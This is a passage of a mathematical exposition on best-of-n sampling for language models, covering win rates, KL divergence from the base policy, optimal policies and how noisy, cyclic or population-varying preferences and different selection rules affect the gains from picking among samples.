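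Some evidence favours leaving ties out when rating models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), people who compared two models' answers called a draw 30–40% of the time. Ratings calculated without the draws predicted outcomes 1–3% more accurately. Draws were more common on very easy and highly objective questions, which suggests that a draw often reflects the question more than the models' relative strength.

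Experimenters can also reduce ties by changing how the judge works. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one separately, the tie rate on 7,000 pairs fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. The judge also captured 61.2% of the possible gain over random choice, up from 21.1%, although 500 of the pairs were easy controls that inflated the overall result. Many of the ties therefore came from coarse scores rather than an inability to tell the responses apart.

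## What does the higher win rate cost in samples and in distance from the base policy?

A selector that rewards polite answers may also happen to pick long ones, so traits that nobody scored can change along with the ones the selector rewards. Beirami and colleagues give the usual reason for limiting this change, which is that a policy close to the base policy largely keeps the base policy's capabilities. The drawbacks of best-of-n are therefore the n samples it needs and the distance it moves the distribution of responses from the base policy.

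Researchers usually measure the distance by the KL divergence. For a new policy q,

KL = the average of log(q(y)/π(y)), where y comes from q.

If q produces only half of the base policy's responses, each twice as often as π does, the KL is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The KL is zero only if q and π are identical.

### The formula for a strict ranking

With a strict ranking and no repeats, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the density of the winner's percentile, U. Therefore

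KL = average of log(n·Uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n−1) · (average of log U).

The average of log U is ∫₀¹ log u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses the same approach. The result, like the win rate, is the same for every model and prompt.

| n | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 |
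| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.204 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.175 |

The KL grows only with the logarithm of n, but it keeps growing after the win rate has levelled off. For large n, each doubling of n adds almost 0.69 nats. No selector can make a response more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. A failure that occurs once in a million base-policy samples therefore occurs at most 64 times in a million under best-of-64, even if the selector scores it highly.

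### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues list six earlier papers, including one by Stiennon and colleagues, that give the formula as the exact KL. They disprove this with a model that has only two responses, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-n returns the bad response with probability 1/2ⁿ, so as n grows, the probability of the good response rises from 1/2 towards 1, which at most doubles it. The true KL therefore stays below log 2 for every n, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 8, the true KL is 0.668 and the formula gives 1.204.

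The formula overestimates the KL because it treats every percentile as a separate response. In the two-response model, the good response occupies all percentiles from 0.5 to 1. Best-of-8 multiplies the probability density at the top of that range by 8 and at the bottom by 1/16, but the text is the same throughout, so only the average factor matters. Averaging the factors cannot raise the KL because x log x is convex, so the formula is an upper bound for any finite set of responses. Published plots that use it sometimes overstate the KL of best-of-n and never understate it.

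The formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)·Σπ(y)². If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is accurate when n²δ is small. This condition is stricter than the one for the win rate, which requires only that nδ be small. If the top response has probability ε, the true KL approaches log(1/ε) as n grows, but it can level off before then. One of Beirami and colleagues' examples has five responses, where the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, the sample almost certainly includes the second-best response but probably not the best, and the KL is about 1.41 instead of the formula's 3.62. It rises further only when n is large enough that the sample is likely to include the best response.

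To correct the formula in practice, they propose an estimator that needs only n and the probability ε that the base policy gives to the selected response:

(1−ε)ⁿ · (log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n) + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) · log((1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε).

In the two-response model with n = 8, the estimator gives 0.672, close to the true KL of 0.668. The estimator's average is conjectured never to fall below the true KL, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials support the conjecture.

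The tie-breaking rule affects the KL from the base policy but not the win rate. For the earlier model that never repeats a program and passes the tests half the time, the KL stays below log 2 if the selector picks at random among the passing programs. If it picks the alphabetically last one instead, it ranks the programs strictly, so the KL is the full log n − (n−1)/n.

### The highest win rate at a given KL

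Is there a better way to spend the same KL? Gui and colleagues find the best possible policy under a strict ranking without repeats. It multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its percentile, e^(cu), and then divides by Z = (eᶜ − 1)/c so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant c > 0 sets the strength of the reweighting. In a slightly simplified form, their Theorem 1 gives

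win rate = 1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) − 1/c

KL = c · (win rate) − log((eᶜ − 1)/c).

The proof uses an identity that holds for every policy q:

c · (win rate of q) − KL(q from the base policy) = log Z − KL(q from the reweighted policy).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when q is the reweighted policy. The left side is therefore largest for that policy, so no other policy with the same KL can have a higher win rate.

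Best-of-n wins almost as often as the optimal policy at the same KL divergence from the base policy. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the optimal policy wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. Gui and colleagues report this gap as less than one percentage point. At n = 4 the win rates are 80.4% and 80%, and at n = 64 they agree to within a thousandth of a percentage point.

Best-of-2 and the optimal policy at the same KL differ mainly in how they treat bad responses. Best-of-2 multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by 2u, so the worst responses almost vanish and the best become twice as likely. The optimal policy leaves the worst responses with about 26% of their former probability and makes the best 2.5 times as likely. The difference fades for larger n because almost all selected responses have percentiles near 1, where log u is close to u − 1. This makes uⁿ⁻¹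 close to an exponential in u, which is the form of the optimal policy's weighting.

Best-of-n gives the highest average reward possible at its KL if the reward is the logarithm of the percentile u, because its factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to an exponential of log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that, up to shifting and rescaling, this is the only reward for which best-of-n is optimal in this sense when no two responses have the same reward.

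For other rewards, best-of-n can be far from optimal. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays well below the best trade-off between average reward and KL until n is about 50. At n = 2, it raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.145, whereas the best policy with the same KL reaches 0.174. Its win rate, however, is within 0.02 points of the best possible at that KL. Best-of-2 uses only the order of the responses, so it ignores the fact that the top reward is five times the next.

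Using a random number of samples instead of a fixed one can slightly lower the KL at a given win rate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and keeps the best response. Its KL is at most 0.007 nats above the optimum, compared with 0.020 nats for best-of-2 at the same win rate.

All of this assumes that KL is the right measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues doubt that it is, because policies with the same KL can behave very differently. In their experiments, the estimated KL did not reflect large changes in response length. They see it as an advantage that best-of-n limits the KL without requiring an estimate. A policy trained with a penalty on estimated KL may learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

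### Can repeats improve the trade-off?

Repeated responses lower both the win rate and the KL of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off never improves as a result. According to their Conjecture 7.2, a win rate of τ always requires a KL of at least

log(τ/(1−τ)) + 1/τ − 2.

For τ = n/(n+1), this equals log n − (n−1)/n, so the conjectured limit is the curve that best-of-n follows under a strict ranking without repeats.

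No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have been published, but a model with four responses is enough to refute it as stated. From worst to best:

| Base policy | Best of two | Average win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.9 |

Best-of-2 wins 65.2% of the time with a KL of 0.1592. Under the conjecture, that win rate would require a KL of at least 0.1616, or equivalently, a KL of 0.1592 would allow a win rate of at most 65.1%.

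The violation is small. Under a strict ranking, best-of-2 suppresses the worst responses more than the optimal policy does. Here the worst 40% of the output is a single response, which keeps 0.4 of its former probability. This weaker suppression causes the violation because it reduces KL by more than enough to offset the lost wins.

The optimal curve from the previous section still holds for finite sets. If a tie counts as half a win, spreading each response's probability evenly over the percentiles it occupies changes neither the policy's KL nor its win rate. The same limit therefore applies to every policy on a finite set, and at this KL it is 66.0%.

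### Sampling until a response is good enough

A user can keep sampling until a response passes a threshold, rather than fixing n. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If each sample passes with probability a, the method returns a random response from the top fraction a of the model's output and needs 1/a samples on average.

A fresh response from the base policy falls below the threshold with probability 1 − a, in which case it loses to the selected response. Otherwise, the two are equally likely to win. The selected response's win rate is therefore (1 − a) + a/2 = 1 − a/2. Every response above the threshold becomes 1/a times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the KL is log(1/a).

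With a = 1/2, the method takes two samples on average and wins 75% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. But its KL from the base policy is 0.693, compared with 0.193 for best-of-2. Matching best-of-2's KL requires accepting 82% of samples, which lowers the win rate to about 59%.

| n | Best-of-n | Threshold, n samples on average | Threshold, same KL as best-of-n | Best possible at that KL |
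|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 58.8% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 87.5% | 73.5% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 93.8% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.5% |

The threshold is better when measured by samples, so a company that pays for every sample and only wants good answers should prefer it. Best-of-n is better when measured by KL, and the company should prefer it if it wants its assistant to stay close to a base policy it has already tested.

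No method that returns one of its own samples can have a higher win rate than the threshold for the same average number of samples. The following argument for this is not in Beirami and colleagues' paper. A method that draws n samples on average draws any particular response y an average of n·π(y) times, so it can't return y with a higher probability than this. Its win rate is highest if it reaches this limit for the top 1/n of responses and never returns the rest, as the threshold does. The threshold's loss rate is 1/(2n), so the loss rate of best-of-n, 1/(n+1), is always less than twice the minimum. Sriraman and Block prove a related result that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method that can only draw samples and score them has a smaller worst-case shortfall in win rate than best-of-n.

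The threshold has practical drawbacks. The user has to know which score marks the top fraction a, and that score can differ for every prompt. The number of samples is also unpredictable. With a = 1/8, the average is 8 samples, but about one prompt in eight needs more than 16. Best-of-8 always takes 8, and the model can generate them all at once.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer who trains a model to imitate best-of-n needs the n samples only while making the training data, so the KL then matters more than the sampling. Gui and colleagues find that fine-tuning only on the winners makes poor use of the data because it discards the other samples, so they add a second objective that compares the best and worst of the n responses. For each of these two responses, the objective computes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under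 the base policy. If the imitation is perfect, the best response's log ratio exceeds the worst's by (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) on average, which is 1 for n = 2 and about 18 for n = 8. This formula sets the training target, so the developer doesn't have to tune the strength of a KL penalty. A model trained on the comparison alone can meet the target by making both responses less likely and, in practice, writing very long ones instead. Fine-tuning on the winners at the same time counteracts this.

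## What is the win rate of the best of two under general preference probabilities?

With a strict ranking, the best of two wins 2/3 of the time. Real judges may not follow any ranking, because they make mistakes and some have cyclic preferences. The win rate of the best of two can still be calculated exactly from only the base policy and the preference function P.

Suppose the selector and the judge both follow P. The selector draws two responses from the base policy, compares them once and returns the winner. The judge then compares the winner with a third draw. The two comparisons are independent. For example, if P(a ≻ b) = 0.6, the selector may choose a over b, and the judge may then choose another copy of b over a.

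### The distribution after one comparison

Best-of-2 can return a response y in two ways. Either y is the first draw and beats the second, or y is the second draw and beats the first. Each of these has probability π(y)·w(y), where w(y) is again y's average win probability against the base policy. Therefore

π⁽²⁾(y) = 2π(y)w(y).

Selection multiplies the probability of each response y by 2w(y). A response that wins 60% of its comparisons becomes 1.2 times as likely, and one that wins half stays as likely as before.

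Here is the calculation for the earlier Bradley–Terry example, with win probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.778, when the base policy produces a, b and c equally often.

| Response | Base policy | w(y) | Best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.333 | 0.626 | 0.417 |
| b | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.356 |
| c | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.227 |

The formula has appeared in several fields. In evolutionary computation, the same step is known as binary tournament selection. Laslier and Laslier (2018), in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, derive it for preferences that are deterministic but possibly cyclic. They study an urn of balls, with one colour for each alternative. In each round, two random balls compete and the urn gains a ball of the winner's colour. They write the probability that the winner is y as π(y)(1 + g(y)), where the margin g(y) is the probability that y beats a random draw minus the probability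 that it loses. Since g = 2w − 1, this equals 2π(y)w(y).

Zhang and Ranganath derive the result for arbitrary preference probabilities. They consider a developer who draws pairs of responses from a model, picks a winner from each pair with a single comparison, and fine-tunes the model on the winners. If the fine-tuning works perfectly, the new model produces y with probability 2π(y)w(y), so a single sample from it has the same distribution as the best of two samples from the original model.

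### From the distribution to a variance

The selected response y beats a fresh draw with probability w(y). Averaging over the responses that best-of-2 returns gives

win rate = Σ 2π(y)w(y) · w(y) = 2E[w²],

where E is the average over the base policy. The average of w itself is 1/2, because two draws from the same source are equally likely to win. The variance of w is therefore E[w²] − 1/4, and

win rate = 1/2 + 2Var(w).

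In the Bradley–Terry example, the variance is 0.0141 and the win rate is 52.8%. If the judge ranked a above b above c without error, w would be 5/6 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c, and the win rate would be 64.8%. Under a strict ranking without repeats, w(y) is the percentile of y. A uniform percentile has variance 1/12, so the win rate is 1/2 + 2/12 = 2/3, as before.

This identity is Theorem 5.1 of Zhang and Ranganath, who present it as an extension of the best-of-2 result by Gui and colleagues. They conclude that the gain depends on how much the responses differ in how well the judge likes them. If the judge likes all of a model's responses equally, choosing between two of them gives no gain, however differently they are worded. With many prompts, the variance in the formula is the average of the variances within each prompt.

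They also tested the prediction on Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model. A second model, acting as judge, labelled the training pairs and measured the win rates. Fine-tuning on the winners produced about the win rate the theory predicts. Reinforcement learning has a higher theoretical win rate but fell well short of it, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation.

*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) gives a related result in continuous time. Competitors grow or shrink at a rate proportional to their average margin, which is the form of the replicator equation in biology. The population's gain against its own earlier state is an average of squared margins, so it can't be negative, even if the competition is cyclic. Klimenko warns that the same change may look like a loss from another point of view.

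For example, a base policy for rock-paper-scissors might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Best-of-2 then plays rock 50%, paper 31.25% and scissors 18.75% of the time, and has a 51.6% win rate against the base policy. Against a player who always chooses scissors, however, its win rate is 59.4%, lower than the base policy's 62.5%.

### When two samples are no better than one

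A variance is never negative, so the win rate of best-of-2 is at least 1/2 for every preference function. It equals 1/2 only if every response the base policy can produce has w(y) = 1/2. This happens if the model always gives the same answer or the judge picks each winner at random with equal probability. It also happens in rock-paper-scissors if the base policy plays all three moves equally often, even though one of any two different moves always beats the other.

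Laslier and Laslier characterise this case using a game in which two players each choose a response and the player with the preferred response wins. An optimal strategy randomises over responses so that it wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. They prove that, for certain preferences, best-of-2 leaves the base policy unchanged exactly when the base policy is the optimal strategy for the game restricted to the responses it can produce.

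The optimal strategy is also the Nash equilibrium that Munos and colleagues want a language model to learn. If a model reached this equilibrium exactly, each response it produced would win half of its comparisons against responses sampled from the model. Best-of-2 with the same P would then have no effect, even if the model's responses varied, because the selector would favour none of them overall.

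### Why the win rate cannot exceed 2/3

A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the identity by itself allows a win rate of up to 1. Zhang and Ranganath show that the win rate stays below 1 if the model has at least three responses. The true limit is 2/3. No published proof of this limit seems to exist, but a short one follows from the identity.

Draw three responses and compare each pair once. Since w(y) is the chance that y beats a random draw, E[w²] is the probability that the first response beats both of the others. Each of the three responses has the same chance of doing this, and at most one of them can succeed. The win rate is 2E[w²], so

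win rate = (2/3) × (probability that one of the three beats both others) ≤ 2/3.

To see which preferences come closest to the limit, fix three responses and write p = P(a ≻ b), q = P(b ≻ c) and r = P(c ≻ a). The probability that one of them beats both others is

p(1 − r) + q(1 − p) + r(1 − q).

This expression is linear in each of the three probabilities when the other two are fixed, so it reaches its maximum and minimum at points where all three are 0 or 1. There are eight such combinations. Six of them rank the three responses, and the expression equals 1. The other two are cycles, in which each response wins once, and the expression equals 0.

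If no response beats both others, the three results form a cycle. Let c be the probability that this happens with three random responses. Then

win rate = (2/3)(1 − c).

This holds whether preferences are noisy or deterministic. If the judge decides each of the three comparisons by a coin toss, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so c = 1/4 and the win rate is 1/2. The win rate is at least 1/2 for every preference function, so c is never more than 1/4.

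The formula also lets an experimenter estimate the win rate without running best-of-2. The experimenter can draw three responses for each prompt, compare every pair once and count the rounds with a clear winner. If 87% of the rounds have a clear winner, the estimated win rate is two thirds of that, or 58%.

A win rate of exactly 2/3 requires c, the probability that three draws form a cycle, to be 0. If two random responses have an uncertain comparison with probability δ, then the first of three draws has an uncertain comparison with both of the others with probability at least δ². Whichever of those two beats the other, the uncertain results can complete a cycle, so c is above 0 whenever δ is. Repeated responses have the same effect, because a response has an even chance against its own copy. A win rate of 2/3 therefore requires a strict ranking with no repeats, apart from exceptions of probability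 zero. A finite set of responses can only come close. Ten equally likely responses in a strict ranking, for example, give a win rate of 66.5%.

### Cyclic preferences without noise

If every comparison is certain and responses never repeat, c is the share of random triples that are cyclic. Suppose a model writes brief, friendly and formal responses equally often. The judge prefers any brief response to any friendly one, any friendly response to any formal one, and any formal response to any brief one. Between two responses in the same style, the judge prefers the more accurate one, and no two are equally accurate.

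Three answers form a cycle only if they are in three different styles, which has probability 2/9. The win rate of the best of two is therefore (2/3)(7/9), or 51.9%. If the judge ranked the styles instead, the win rate would be 66.7%. The variance formula also gives 51.9%. A brief answer beats all the friendly ones, none of the formal ones and some share of the other brief ones, so its average win probability is between 1/3 and 2/3, with the most accurate brief answers at the top of that range. The same is true of the other two styles.

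Certain preferences can also bring the win rate down to 1/2 without any repeats. This happens, for example, when the responses are spread evenly around a circle and each one beats those within half a turn clockwise. Every response then beats half of the others. Three random points on the circle form a cycle when the triangle between them contains the centre, which has probability 1/4, the highest possible value of c.

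A few cycles make little difference. If one triple in a hundred is cyclic, the win rate is 66%.

The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith published a closely related count in 1940 for experiments in which a judge compares every pair from a set of N objects. If an object wins s comparisons, it beats both others in s(s−1)/2 triples. Any triple in which no object does this is cyclic, so

number of cyclic triples = N(N−1)(N−2)/6 − Σ s(s−1)/2.

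The number of cycles therefore depends only on how many comparisons each object won, and it is largest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. The win rate of the best of two likewise depends only on the variance of w, so it can be the same under two judges who disagree about many individual pairs.

### Why noise counts twice

Suppose there is a true ranking without repeats, but every comparison comes out wrong with probability e. A response at percentile u then wins with probability

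w = u(1 − e) + (1 − u)e = e + (1 − 2e)u.

The errors shrink the spread of w by a factor of 1 − 2e, so they shrink its variance by the square of that factor:

win rate = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)²/6.

When the judge has an error rate of 15%, the win rate is 58.2%, so about half of the 16.7-point advantage over a single sample is lost.

The factor is squared because errors occur in both selecting and judging. Under the true ranking, the better of two responses beats a third draw 2/3 of the time and the worse one 1/3 of the time. If the selector has a 15% error rate, it picks the worse one 15% of the time, so a perfect judge would prefer the selected response 0.85 × 2/3 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 61.7% of the time, which is 11.7 points above 50%. A judge with the same error rate reduces this advantage by another 30%, to 8.2 points.

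| Error rate e | Errors in one step only | Errors in both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5% | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| 15% | 61.7% | 58.2% |
| 30% | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The middle column gives the same value whether the errors occur in selection or in the final judgement. A developer could remove most of the selection errors by having several people vote on which of the two responses to return, if their errors are independent. But if the final judgement still has a 15% error rate, the measured win rate can't rise above 61.7%.

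The win rate rises again as the error rate increases above 50%, because the formula contains a square. If the selector and the judge are both always wrong, the selector returns the worse response and the judge prefers it 2/3 of the time.

Experimenters rarely know e, because they don't know the true ranking. They can measure how often two independent comparisons of the same pair agree. Call this rate A. Both comparisons are right with probability (1 − e)² and both are wrong with probability e², so A = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)²/2. Substituting this into the win rate gives

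win rate = (1 + A)/3.

This relation also appears to be unpublished. The labellers used by Stiennon and colleagues agreed 72% of the time. If labellers like these both selected and judged, the best of two would win 57.3% of the time. At the researchers' own agreement rate of 65%, it would win 55%. These figures are rough because they assume that all pairs are equally hard.

In practice, people make more mistakes on close pairs, and those mistakes lower the win rate less. Suppose a judge tosses a coin when two responses are less than 10 percentile points apart and is always right otherwise. The judge's overall error rate is 9.5%. The win rate is 65.8%, compared with 60.9% if the same errors were spread evenly over all pairs. The coin tosses change the average win probability only for responses near the top or bottom of the ranking. Any other response loses some comparisons to slightly worse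 responses but wins equally many against slightly better ones.

Noise also produces cycles where the preferences have none. With an error rate of e on every pair, three comparisons form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), or 12.75% at e = 0.15. So if an experimenter compares each pair only once and finds that one triple in eight is cyclic, that is not yet a reason to conclude that the judge has cyclic preferences. Repeating the comparisons would help, because taking majorities over many repetitions removes the cycles caused by noise but not those in the preferences themselves.

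### One person or two?

Munos and colleagues interpret P(y ≻ y') as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y', but they do not specify whether the same person makes all the comparisons. The variance formula applies if one random person selects the response and another, chosen independently, judges it. If the same person does both, the win rate can be much higher.

Suppose that each person has a strict ranking, picks their favourite of two responses and then compares it with the opponent. If no responses repeat, the counting argument for strict rankings applies to each person separately, so each person prefers their own pick 2/3 of the time. The population average is therefore also 2/3, however much people disagree.

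Take three users with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and a base policy that produces A, B and C equally often. The user with the ranking ABC selects the better of two responses, and each of the three users then compares it with a third draw:

| Judge's ranking | Win rate |
|---|---|
| ABC (the user who selected) | 64.8% |
| BCA | 42.6% |
| CAB | 42.6% |
| Average of the three | 50.0% |

Users prefer their own picks 64.8% of the time, slightly less than 2/3 because the same response can be drawn more than once. With an independently chosen judge, the win rate is 50%, as the variance formula predicts, because each response wins half of its comparisons across the population. Users who receive someone else's pick would be better off with a randomly drawn response.

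The difference matters when researchers test a product. A chat service may show each user two answers and let the user keep one. If other people judge the kept answers, the researchers may find almost no gain, even though the users are much happier with their own picks. If the service instead uses one reward model to select for everybody, each user receives a choice based on other people's preferences, so separate judges are appropriate.

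In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), Cai and Zheng consider a model that writes k responses, from which the user picks a favourite. The same user then judges that favourite against one response from another model. They prove that the best win rate a model can guarantee against every such opponent is k/(k+1), or 2/3 for k = 2. A model may need special training to reach this guarantee, but it needs no training to reach 2/3 against a fresh draw from itself.

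Their results extend to people who choose with some randomness, under the Plackett–Luce model. This model generalises Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two responses, and a person picks each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If a person chooses among two candidates and the opponent all at once, they pick one of the candidates with probability 2/3 on average, however random the choice is. This follows from symmetry, because all three responses come from the same source.

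In the Bradley–Terry example with a, b and c, the same person would prefer the best of two only 52.8% of the time if selecting and judging were separate comparisons. Noise therefore lowers the win rate only if it changes between selecting and judging. If a person's mood affects every choice but stays the same for the whole round, they behave like someone with a strict ranking for that round.

When people judge their own picks, P alone doesn't determine the win rate. The three users above have the same preference table as the population described by Munos and colleagues, in which each member is indifferent about two of the three pairs. Both populations give a win rate of 50% with separate judges. If people judge their own picks and toss a coin when indifferent, the win rate is 64.8% for the three users but only 53.7% for the other population, because its members have fewer preferences for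 the selection to satisfy.

A mix of rankings can't produce every preference table, either. No ranking can place a above b, b above c and c above a, so each person agrees with at most two of these three statements. Averaged over any population of people with rankings,

P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) + P(c ≻ a) ≤ 2.

The three users reach this limit, with 2/3 for each term. In rock-paper-scissors, the sum is 3, so a cycle in which every preference is certain can't come from disagreement between people who each have a ranking. At least some people must have cyclic preferences. Letting people judge their own picks then doesn't restore the win rate of 2/3. If everyone has rock-paper-scissors preferences and the base policy plays all three moves equally often, the best of two wins half the time, whoever judges.

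## What happens with more than two samples when preferences are noisy or cyclic?

One comparison is enough to choose between two candidates, but comparisons among three or more can form a cycle, either through noise or because the preferences themselves are cyclic. The selector then needs a rule that turns comparisons into a choice, and the win rate depends on that rule. Suppose again that the selector and a separate judge both follow the preference function P.

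### Four selection rules

The most direct rule is to return the candidate with the highest average win probability, w(y), which voting theorists call the Borda score. Since w(y) is the chance that y beats a fresh draw from the base policy, no other rule has a higher win rate against such a draw. The selector rarely has the exact value of w, but it can estimate w by comparing each candidate with the others.

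A *knockout tournament* compares candidates in pairs and repeats this with the winners until one is left. It needs n − 1 comparisons, whereas comparing every possible pair takes n(n−1)/2. For n = 64, that is 63 comparisons instead of 2,016.

With a *fitted reward*, the usual form of best-of-n, the selector returns the candidate with the highest score under a Bradley–Terry reward model.

An *equilibrium mixture* is a way of choosing at random among the candidates that wins at least half the time on average against any one of them. It comes from a game in which two players each choose a candidate and the preferred one wins. Players may choose at random, for instance by playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. The game is zero-sum because any increase in one player's chance of winning is an equal decrease in the other's. Every zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a Nash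 equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In this game both players can use the same equilibrium mixture, and the selector draws its response from it. If one candidate beats all the others, the mixture consists of that candidate alone.

The rules can disagree even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the base policy produces a, b and c equally often, with these preferences:

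| | a | b | c | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.533 |
| **b** | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.633 |
| **c** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

Response a beats each of the others, but b has the highest average because it beats c so heavily.

| Rule | Win rate, n = 4 | Win rate, very large n |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average win probability | 61.1% | 63.3% |
| Fitted reward | 61.1% | 63.3% |
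| Knockout, one comparison per match | 55.7% | 53.3% |
| Equilibrium mixture | 54.9% | 53.3% |

The knockout's win rate rises to about 58.4% at n = 32 and n = 64 and then falls. In the early rounds b does well because it often meets c. Once most c samples are eliminated, b's main opponent is a, which beats it 55% of the time, so a very large tournament almost always returns a. More samples can therefore lower the win rate against the base policy, even though the selector uses the same preferences as the judge.

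### Why the best average can lose to a particular rival

Returning b makes sense if the only goal is to beat the base policy, but not if the opponent is expected to be a, which beats b more often than not. The average win probability weights each opponent by how often the base policy produces it, so a large margin over a common weak response can outweigh a narrow loss to a strong one. In the example, b has a higher average than a only if c makes up more than one ninth of the base policy's output.

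A fitted reward inherits this property. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the links between voting theory and training on human comparisons. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses exactly by average win probability, even if the true preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. At the best fit, the average win probability that the reward predicts for each response must equal the actual one:

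w(y) = average of 1/(1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))), where z is a random comparison response.

If the prediction for some response were too low, raising that response's reward would improve the fit. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher reward always has a higher w. Zermelo found this identity first, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) includes a version of the theorem for a finite set in which all alternatives count equally.

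The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score. In the proof, w is an average over the responses in the training data. If those came from a different model, the reward ranks responses by how well they do against that model's responses. Munos and colleagues consider this dependence a weakness of reward models. A preference model takes both responses as input, so its target does not depend on how often each response occurs in the data.

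Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If the training data contain many paraphrases of c, c's weight in the average rises and so does b's reward, even though nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which can easily phrase one answer in many slightly different ways.

Developers may also change the ranking by replacing the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward, a practice Halpern and colleagues describe as common. The fitted reward then gives higher scores to responses that win many majority contests, whatever the margin. In the example it would rank a first, so the win rate for very large n would fall from 63.3% to 53.3%.

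### Why no rule exceeds n/(n+1)

With a separate judge, no selection rule can have a win rate above n/(n+1), whatever the preference function. No one seems to have published this general bound, but it follows from a known result about tournament scores.

As before, the win rate is the average w of the selected responses, which is at most the average of the highest w among n draws. The remaining step is to show that the latter average cannot exceed n/(n+1).

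Take any set of responses that has total probability s under the base policy, and draw two responses, Y and Y'. The total w of the set is the probability that Y belongs to the set and beats Y'. Both draws belong to the set with probability s², and then Y wins half the time by symmetry. Only Y belongs to it with probability s(1 − s), and then Y can at most win every time. So

total w of the set ≤ s²/2 + s(1 − s) = s − s²/2.

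Dividing by s gives an average w of at most 1 − s/2, so no tenth of a model's output can have an average win probability above 95%.

Now arrange all responses along a line from 0 to 1 in order of w, giving each a length equal to its probability. A random draw lands at a uniformly random point. Place n draws on the line and let s be the distance from the second-highest draw to the top. The highest draw is equally likely to be anywhere in that top stretch, so its average w is at most 1 − s/2. The n draws divide the line into n + 1 gaps with an average length of 1/(n+1), and s covers the top two gaps, so its average is 2/(n+1). Therefore

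win rate ≤ 1 − (1/2) · 2/(n+1) = n/(n+1).

The bound on a set's total w is a continuous form of a theorem that Landau published in 1953. In a tournament where every pair of players meets once, any k players play k(k−1)/2 matches among themselves, so together they have at least that many wins. Landau proved that any list of whole-number scores that satisfies this condition and has the right overall total can come from some tournament. *Tournament limits* (Thörnblad, 2016) extends the theorem to a continuum of players, where a set of size s has a total score of at least s²/2. Applying this to the responses outside a set gives the upper bound of s − s²/2 for the set.

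Moon extended Landau's theorem to uncertain matches in 1963. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, give new proofs of this result and explain it in terms of spread. The players' expected scores are never more spread out than the scores in a strict ranking. For best-of-n, this means that w is never more spread out than a uniform variable. When w is less spread out, picking the top of n draws gains less, just as a smaller variance of w lowers the win rate for two samples.

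When n is at least 2, only a strict ranking without repeats reaches the bound of n/(n+1), apart from exceptions of probability zero. This is because reaching the bound requires w to be uniform, and Thörnblad proves that no other preference structure has uniform scores. If the same person selects and judges, the argument applies to that person's preference function, so averaging over people cannot raise the win rate above the bound either.

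### A second ceiling

As n grows, n/(n+1) approaches 1, but the win rate may level off well below 1. The win rate is an average of w(y) over the selected responses, so it cannot exceed the largest w of any response the base policy can produce.

Suppose a base policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 0.2 each. With the remaining probability of 0.4, it produces a fourth response that loses to all three. Rock draws with other rocks, beats scissors and the fourth response, and loses to paper, so

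w(rock) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7.

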